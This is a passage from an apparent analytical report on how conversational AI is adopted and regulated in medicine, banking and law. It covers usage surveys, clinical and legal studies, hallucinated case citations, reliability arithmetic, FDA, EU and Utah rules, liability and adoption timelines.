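| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
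| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In nearly every row, a doctor reads the output before anything happens to a patient. The AMA asked about tasks, not products, so a doctor who pastes an article into a public chatbot is counted the same as one whose hospital has bought a specialised tool. The AMA also found that 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy with tools that their institution did not provide, compared with 42% for tools that it did.

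Tools that talk to patients directly are rarer. The AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* found that in 2024, 10% of doctors reported chatbots for customer service and 10% reported tools that give patients health recommendations. Neither is among the seven uses in the 2026 table. Among doctors who thought health recommendations from AI were relevant to their work, 40% already used them or expected to by the end of 2026. The share among all doctors must be lower, because that figure leaves out doctors who saw no use for them.

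The survey relies on self-reporting, and someone who has tried a tool a few times may count as a user. Companies' own figures need even more caution. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, repeats OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use its AI tool every day to look up medical research. In the AMA's survey, 39% of doctors used any AI to summarise research. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of those doctors use OpenEvidence's tool daily, which is unlikely.

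In the AMA's survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Doctors are fairly comfortable with patients using AI for questions about medication, but much less comfortable with them using it for test results. About half would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret a pathology report. The AMA's summary says that this half would "never" want it, but only 26% chose that answer.

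### Banks, insurers and investment firms

Banks had chatbots before ChatGPT. Bank of America introduced its assistant, Erica, in 2018. Erica matches what a customer asks to one of several hundred known requests, such as finding a past payment, and responds with an answer or action the bank has prepared. Because it doesn't compose its own answers, it can't give a customer a made-up policy, but it is of little help with questions nobody anticipated. By the bank's count, nearly 50 million customers had used Erica by August 2025.

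The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2023 that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and estimated that 37% of Americans had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. If these chatbots count as conversational AI, it was already common in retail banking before language models arrived. It is still unclear how far banks will replace prepared answers with generated ones.

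The best recent figures come from the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms. They published it on 26 October 2026, and 196 firms answered. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. These figures cover every kind of AI, and the mix has shifted towards language models and similar systems. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. The two categories are not quite the same, but that doesn't explain the whole increase.

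In a smaller group of 105 firms asked more detailed questions, 80% were using AI agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year.

| What the firms' AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with a person's approval for some steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |
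| Communicate with customers automatically | 16% (34% including plans) |
| Execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers | at most 9% each, including plans |

Every firm with agents seems to use them to support decisions. About 17 firms (16%) have agents that communicate with customers, and two (2%) have broadly independent agents. If two or three firms had answered differently, the figures at the bottom of the table would change noticeably, but the gap between advising staff and acting alone would still be large.

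Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the survey's results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and that both the respondents and the questions changed after 2024, so part of the rise from 75% to 86% may come from those changes. Use is also concentrated in a few firms. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten of the 196 respondents ran 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered most important. A small insurer may have only one AI system, used in its IT department.

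Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) similarly found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level, but only 40% described themselves as scaling it up or transforming their business with it. Neither survey measures how many customers ever receive an answer from a language model.

Many customers ask chatbots for financial advice outside their bank. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 46,000 retail bank customers worldwide and found that nearly a quarter already used generative AI for their finances, according to The Business Times' *Banks enter a critical era of AI adoption* (2026). Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reports that four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers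 realise they have no recourse if they act on bad advice from a general chatbot. Regulators' surveys of firms cover bank staff who use AI at work, but not customers who ask ChatGPT which fund to buy.

### Lawyers

Figures for law are older and less detailed. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers said their firms used AI-based tools, up from 11% a year earlier. The share is probably much higher now, because use among doctors rose from 48% to 72% between roughly the time of that survey and early 2026, and lawyers spend even more of their day than doctors do on drafting, searching and summarising.

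The bar association's question combines the first two kinds of use, staff chatbots and drafting tools. The difference matters in law because a general chatbot answers from what it learned in training, while specialised legal tools search a database of real cases and statutes and give the model the results, a method called retrieval. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread real ones.

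### What happens when doctors use AI

Note-taking is the most common clinical use of conversational AI and the easiest to test. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use one of two AI note-taking tools, or neither, for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits was probably larger. A doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would gain about 11 minutes from a 9.5% saving, and would still have to check the text for errors.

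Diagnosis is harder to improve, even with a model that is good at it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US doctors on written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference works, and the rest had only the reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 may not have known how to prompt it, or may have trusted their own first idea over its answer. Written cases are also easier for a model than real patients, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

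The Penda Health study in Kenya is the strongest evidence with real patients, partly because its designers tried to solve the problem of clinicians not using the AI. Penda runs clinics in Nairobi, where most of the staff are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinicians had to click a button to use its first AI tool, introduced in 2024, and did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically as a safety net.

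Whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with local treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician makes every decision. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, used for example when the vital signs are missing, opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

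Penda took several attempts to settle when the check should run. It first considered the moment when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians would also have started ignoring red alerts if there had been too many.

Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewing the written records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, which implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Errors were common in both groups, so even an imperfect assistant can help.

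The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. An 80% chance of doing so would require answers from about 48,000 patients, half in each group, which is more than the number of visits in the whole study. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large drop in errors may improve outcomes only slightly.

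There are other reasons for caution. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model, or for Penda, which built the tool. The reviewers saw only the records, so they could have counted an error when a clinician asked the right questions but did not write down the answers. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better record-keeping would show most. The effect also grew after Penda began actively encouraging its clinicians to use the tool, so the result reflects the combined effect of the software and the campaign. However, the tool's first check came back red in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end, which suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts.

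GPT-4o was not ideal, and it is far behind the models of 2026, but Penda judged that a fast answer mattered more than a better-reasoned one, since advice that arrives after the patient has left is useless. An earlier system without AI, which showed fixed reminders for common conditions, had already helped raise Penda's compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in medical AI is now putting models to use, rather than their quality.

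Evidence on systems that talk to patients without a doctor is weaker. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had actors play patients in text chats with 20 primary care doctors and with AMIE, a language model that Google trained for medical conversation. Specialists who did not know which chats were with AMIE rated it higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures. But text chat, the normal medium for a language model, is unusual for doctors, who could not see or examine the patients. Actors who have learned a case also describe their symptoms more clearly than many sick people do.

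### Results in finance

Financial firms publish far less about results than about adoption, and nothing in finance compares with the Penda study. The closest large experiment is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company as it gradually gave them a tool that suggested replies. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. Bank call centres do similar work, though a wrong answer about a loan harms the customer more than one about software.

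Complaints and inspections offer some evidence of how well customer-facing assistants work, but no error rates. The US consumer bureau's 2023 report described bank customers stuck in loops of useless answers, unable to reach a person. The FCA, drawing on its observations of firms' testing in 2026, criticised firms that exaggerated what their AI could do or launched automated customer services without enough testing. The Paypers also reports a better example, a firm whose chatbot uses a regularly updated list of warning signs to spot vulnerable customers who may need a human adviser.

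Many firms may not know how well their own AI works. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had policies on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reviewed their systems periodically. Firms also rely heavily on outside suppliers and know less about the AI they buy. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from third parties.

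### Legal drafting and invented cases

Law has better experiments. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students did six realistic tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with the specialised legal tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. But o1-preview also led to more invented material in the students' work. Work done with Vincent, which retrieves real legal sources, contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

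Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that firms were already paying for, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest legal publishers. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer versions are probably better.

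Courts have penalized lawyers for citing cases invented by AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six nonexistent court decisions. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, and when he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it said yes. His colleague signed the brief without looking the cases up. Penalties have since become heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines were not deterring people. By the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected several hundred cases of invented citations from around the world.

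Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because the number of briefs lawyers now write with AI is unknown and the cases include only the fabrications that a judge or an opponent noticed. They do show that professionals sometimes sign work without checking it, so a drafting tool is safer than a customer-facing assistant only if someone actually reads the draft.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

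A customer who talks to an assistant usually asks more than one question. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent of each other, all *n* answers are right with probability *p*^*n*. For a conversation with 20 answers:

| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

An assistant that gives correct answers 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in nearly one in five conversations, if each conversation had about 20 answers. For 99 in 100 of those conversations to be free of errors, it could make only one mistake in about 2,000 answers.

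But errors are rarely independent. An assistant that misunderstands a customer's first question will probably get the next few wrong too, and one using an outdated fee list will be wrong about every fee that has changed. GPT-5's results in METR's tests were uneven in the same way.

Suppose a bank's assistant has 10,000 conversations of 20 answers each, and 99% of its answers are right. If the errors are independent, about 1,800 customers receive at least one wrong answer, usually among 19 correct ones. If the errors are as concentrated as possible, 100 customers receive only wrong answers and the other 9,900 receive none. A test that reports only overall accuracy would give 99% in both cases. The second case may be easier to manage, because the bank can look for the kind of conversation that goes wrong and pass it to a person.

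Errors that repeat across customers are more dangerous than isolated ones. A human adviser who misunderstands a rule misleads only their own clients, while an assistant with the same misunderstanding misleads everyone who asks about it. If a second model checks the first and catches 90% of its errors, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. But a checker trained on similar text may accept the same mistakes the first model makes, and then accuracy barely improves.

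Proving that an assistant is this reliable is expensive. If a firm checks a random sample of answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the size of the sample. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, it therefore needs to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. At five minutes each, this would take a qualified person 250 hours. The firm would have to repeat much of this work whenever it switched to a cheaper model.

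It is also reasonable to compare an assistant with the people already doing the work, though. Clinicians at Penda without the tool made treatment errors in roughly half of their visits, and a patient in Nairobi is better off with a careful clinician and an imperfect assistant than with a clinician alone. Bank customers already get wrong answers from call centres. But most firms have not measured how often their own staff are wrong, so they have nothing to compare an assistant with.

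## What do the rules require before a regulated firm can use conversational AI?

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom issues a general licence for conversational AI. Rules for medicine mostly apply to the product, rules for finance to the firm, and rules for legal services to the person who gives the advice. The same language model can therefore be legal for one use and illegal for another. A US hospital needs no approval to let its doctors summarise research with it, but a company needs approval to sell it to patients as a way to diagnose chest pain.

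### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and a device can be software. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the legal definition covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its treatment or prevention. Intended use means what the maker claims and advertises. A general chatbot not offered for medical purposes usually falls outside the definition, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

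In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps professionals make decisions. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, who decides.
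- It shows the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional can judge it independently.

Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third condition, and the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes it as "generally device territory". The fourth condition is awkward for language models because a model's explanation of its advice, however fluent, may not match the process that produced the advice. Showing the guideline passage behind each recommendation is safer, because a doctor can read it without trusting the model. A tool like Penda's, which gives clinicians a warning and a reason, would have a fair chance of exemption in the US if it showed these passages.

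On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the rules for clinical decision support software. It had treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device because it steered the doctor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now uses "enforcement discretion" when only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. This means the FDA still regards the software as a device but does not intend to enforce the device rules. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that software is still likely to be regulated if it analyses images, gives urgent instructions or does not show its logic.

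FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new text doesn't specifically mention AI and the agency skipped the usual public comments. The guidance also isn't binding, so a later commissioner could tighten it again.

### Getting a device approved

The maker of a medical device usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these applications in an average of 112 calendar days. Conversational AI often has no similar predecessor, so its maker may need the "De Novo" route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The agency aims to decide most De Novo requests within 150 days, not counting time the maker spends answering questions, and the whole process often takes close to a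 year.

By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for analysing medical images. It has held two meetings of its Digital Health Advisory Committee to ask outside experts how to handle generative AI. The first, in November 2024, covered devices that can invent facts and give different answers to the same question, and how to monitor them once they are on sale. The second, in November 2025, was about mental health, where a patient may mention suicide during an ordinary conversation. At that point the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee only gives advice, so neither meeting created new rules.

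Approval doesn't guarantee payment either. In July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, proposed its first separate payment category for software-based clinical services. The examples in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) are programs that read heart traces, scans and images of the eye, and none is conversational.

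In Britain, the most common tool, note-taking software that summarises visits with generative AI, may count as a medical device. NHS England told hospitals in 2025 that such software probably needs to be registered as a device of at least the lowest class. In the US, it usually counts as administrative software.

### Privacy and state limits

A US hospital that sends identifiable patient records to an AI company needs a contract that limits what the company may do with them. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account has no such contract and probably breaks HIPAA, the federal privacy law. The law generally does not protect patients who type their own symptoms into a public chatbot, because it covers health providers, insurers and their contractors.

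States license doctors and therapists, so they can also decide what AI may do in those professions. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or holding therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed therapist may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for transcribing sessions. The therapist must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care.

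### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, by contrast, can agree not to enforce particular state rules against a company during a trial, under a 2024 state law. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews patients' existing prescriptions for $4 each. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits renewals to 30, 60 or 90 days and bars the AI from starting a medicine, altering a treatment plan or handling controlled drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew prescriptions alone, with about 10% checked at random.

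The trial has moved slowly. The agreement was to last 12 months from around the start of 2026, and in October doctors were still approving every renewal. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) gives the first results. The AI proposed renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the other cases it recommended getting more information, such as a laboratory test, and the doctors found this justified 69% of the time.

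Out of 100 requests, the doctors therefore agreed with the AI on about 85, made up of 66 renewals and 19 refusals. They thought it was too cautious in about nine cases and too quick to renew in six or seven. The latter matter most for safety, because without a doctor those patients would have received the medicine. The state office's early update reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. The numbers come from a limited set of cases and from doctors who take part in the programme.

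Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the trial, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that the trial put residents at risk, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The state refused to stop the trial but dropped two drugs from the list.

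In October 2026 Utah approved three more trials. In one, Nolla Health uses AI to write prescriptions, including first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels based on photographs of the patient's face. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% in monthly checks. To move from one phase to the next, the AI must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and identify every patient who should not have the drug.

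This is a sensible test, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the state judges Nolla on those alone, an AI that would match the doctors exactly 95% of the time in the long run has a 62% chance of passing, and one that would match them 90% of the time has a 6% chance. The rule about missed patients is even less conclusive. If 10 of the 100 patients should not have the drug and the AI catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would not be for blood thinners.

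### Why banks find language models hard to validate

From 2011, US supervisors expected banks to validate their models, which means having people independent enough to be objective check whether the models work. On 17 April 2026 they replaced that policy with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank supervisors. The guidance describes how validators examine a model's design and data, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. Validation generally comes before first use, and it also applies to models bought from vendors.

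The guidance does not formally apply to conversational AI, because a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. However, they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, and lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell stress that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations on risk management. The supervisors plan to ask the industry for information about generative AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned in July. A US bank therefore has no official test that its chatbot must pass or that would prove the bank had done enough.

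Britain's written rules are stricter. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks there, has applied its own principles on model risk since 2024, and its definition of a model includes systems whose output is not a number.

Each of the three checks is harder with a language model than with a credit score. Vendors rarely disclose their training data or design, so validators usually cannot examine them. A lender can test a credit score by seeing who repays, but often no later event shows whether a language model explained a mortgage correctly. Monitoring is difficult because the vendor may update the model or withdraw it.

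Testing takes more work because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question wrongly one time in 20. A tester who asks once will miss the problem 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester has to ask 59 times, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Doing this for 200 common questions produces 11,800 answers, which would take one person about six months to check at five minutes each. Banks can speed this up by having a second model screen the answers, but then they have to validate the second model too.

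### Advice, records and complaints

Other financial rules apply whether a person or a machine is talking. US brokers must act in the customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and must keep their written communications with customers for at least three years. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, confirmed in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI like any other tool. A lender that refuses credit normally has 30 days to notify the applicant and must be able to give the main reasons, which is hard if a language model made the decision.

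In Britain, a firm needs authorisation from the FCA to give personal investment advice, but usually not to give general information. An assistant with prepared answers avoids giving personal advice because the bank wrote every answer. A language model can move from information to advice within one sentence, for example when a customer asks what a fund invests in and then whether to sell it. Firms also have eight weeks to answer most complaints, after which the customer can go to an independent ombudsman. To respond properly, a firm needs a record of what its assistant told the customer.

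### Confidentiality and unlicensed practice in law

Lawyers do not need a regulator's approval to use AI, but they are responsible for the result. The American Bar Association set out their duties in a 2024 formal opinion. Lawyers must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, check its output, and supervise colleagues who use it. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that learns from what users type. If AI cuts a task from five hours to one, a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for only one hour.

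Customer-facing assistants face stricter rules. Most US states forbid practising law without a licence, which generally includes advising a person on how the law applies to their case. Software can offer forms and general information, but an assistant that tells a tenant whether to fight an eviction risks breaking this rule. England reserves only a few activities, such as conducting a court case, for licensed professionals, and anyone may give legal advice outside those activities. In 2025 the regulator of English solicitors authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its work.

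### What the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk systems face the heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and proof of accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay.

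| Use of AI | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a person can have a mortgage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a judge apply the law to a case | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Simple medical device that its maker certifies itself | No | – |
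| Bank chatbot that explains fees | No, but it must disclose that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Drafting tool for a lawyer | No | – |

Most conversational AI in finance and law is therefore not high-risk, unless it also makes or strongly influences one of the listed decisions. The boundaries are not final, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on them in May. Under the draft, checks on applicants for stock trading or premium credit cards would not be high-risk, because these are not essential services, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the exception for self-certified devices also comes from the draft. That exception covers few diagnostic tools, because EU device law already requires outside certification for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

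The disclosure duty has limits, because a label does not show whether an answer is true or who takes responsibility for it (Jones Walker, *Label Me This*, 2026).

The high-risk duties don't apply to systems in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with a credit system from 2026 could avoid the duties for years by not changing its design significantly. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, which gives the bank a reason to keep an outdated one.

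### Approval times and model generations

A model seldom stays ahead for long. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 after about two months, and in MIRI's data another developer matched Grok 3's score about a week after its release. The table compares some approval and validation times with the growth in time horizons, assuming that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Step | Typical time | Growth in time horizon | Growth with a two-year doubling |
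|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review against an existing device (target) | 112 days | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| Validation in the bank example | 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.2 times |
| FDA review of a new kind of device | about 12 months | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| EU certificate for a medical device | 13 to 18 months | 12 to 32 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |

At the recent pace of AI progress, a newly approved product can be several generations behind, whereas at the pace of Moore's Law it would be only slightly out of date. But the table exaggerates what is lost while waiting for approval, because a model that can complete longer programming tasks is not better by the same amount at medical or financial questions, and the approved product is no worse than it was on the day of the application.

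A firm can keep using the approved model. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, and a firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely. But the firm then gives up the 5- to 10-fold yearly saving from switching to newer, smaller models.

Another option is to agree on future changes in advance. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Swapping one language model for another would be hard to fit into such a plan, because the swap changes every answer at once and the FDA expects specific changes that the maker can verify.

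Tests for such a swap have to be large. Suppose the old model is wrong 2% of the time and the plan allows the new one up to 3%. The maker then needs about 2,400 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of approving a new model that is just as good as the old one, and only a 5% chance of approving one that is wrong 3% of the time. This is feasible if experts have already graded a fixed set of questions, but much harder if someone has to read every new free-text answer.

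The third way is to leave a professional responsible, so that the rules treat the AI as an assistant. This is by far the fastest route, which explains why drafting tools are much more common than systems that decide. It works only if the professional checks the AI's work. Once Nolla's trial reaches its last phase, a doctor could see as few as one prescription in 10, up to a month later. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a check of 100 would find one mistake on average, with a better than one-in-three chance of finding none.

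### Who pays when the system errs

The firm that uses the AI is usually the first to be held responsible for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a traveller whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved families. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A doctor who follows bad advice from AI must still meet the ordinary standard of care, and a lawyer is responsible for every filing. Utah's agreements don't change this. Holland & Knight stresses that the agreements suspend only the state's own enforcement and don't protect companies or doctors from lawsuits. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, though no person writes them, so that clinician may have to defend a decision the software made.

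Recovering the money from the AI company is harder. Its contract often limits what it owes, and US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under the law on defective goods. A new EU directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim from the maker without proving negligence. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a diagnostic chatbot could use it, but an investor who lost savings on a chatbot's advice could not.

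### A necessary check or a costly delay?

Supporters of strict rules point out that patients can't judge medical advice for themselves and that one faulty system can mislead thousands of people. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and doubted that it could. In Utah, outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the state thinks its safeguards protect typical users.

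The opposing view is that waiting also harms people. The Penda trial found one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. At that rate, a network of clinics with 1,000 visits a day would make about 2,100 more treatment errors for each month it waited for such a tool. AI tools can also cost patients less. Nolla's patients pay about $5 a month for the app and $50 for a custom-mixed cream, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. In law, the alternative is often no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Strict rules for banks and hospitals can also push people towards general chatbots, which face fewer rules.

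Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a hidden fault is and how long it would go unnoticed. Suppose a tool like Penda's has a 10% chance of a fault that harms one patient in 20, and that six months of testing would find the fault but nobody would otherwise notice it for two years. For every 1,000 visits a month, testing prevents an expected 120 cases of harm (10% × 50 × 24), but the delay allows about 386 errors that the tool would have prevented (90% × 71.4 × 6). The delay is worthwhile only if a case of harm is more than three times as bad as an ordinary treatment error, which is plausible for a missed heart attack but not for an unnecessary cough medicine.

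If the clinics monitored the tool well enough to notice the fault within two months, the testing would prevent only 10 cases of harm, and there would be little reason for a long delay. Many of the financial firms in the British survey reported no such monitoring.

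## When will conversational AI be common in regulated industries?

Six months of testing is short compared with the years organisations take to adopt a new tool. The date of adoption depends on the definition of "common", and a simple one is use by more than half of the organisations in an industry. This has to apply separately to each of the four kinds of use because adoption differs between them. Among the British financial firms surveyed in 2026, 80% had AI agents that support staff decisions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The definition also gives a dentist with one assistant the same weight as a chain of hospitals, which shifts the dates by years.

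### Why faster models do not give a date

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the time horizon of the best models rose about 7.5-fold, according to press figures for GPT-6 Astra. Over nearly the same months, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17% to 25%, a factor of 1.4. The rise in adoption can't be calculated from the rise in time horizon.

AI use varied widely among firms, even though they could all buy the same models on the same day. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI in early May, compared with about 14% in retail. Part of that gap exists because models are better at programming than at running a shop, but this does not explain why 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer.

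A hospital that wants a drafting tool has to find the money in a budget it set months ago, check the vendor's security, sign a contract that covers patient data, connect the tool to its records system and train its staff. Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't halve the time any of these steps takes. When METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview caused excitement in May, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* likewise argued that a new record would not by itself persuade companies to hand over the work.

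The share of organisations using a new technology usually follows an S-curve. It rises slowly while few people have seen the technology work, fastest around the middle, and slowly again when only the most reluctant organisations are left. The logistic curve, which METR also uses for success rates, describes this by having the odds (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant factor each year. If 5% of firms use a technology and the odds double every year, the share rises to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over the next five years. For the first year or two, the growth in share looks like a steady doubling.

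### The calculation for American firms

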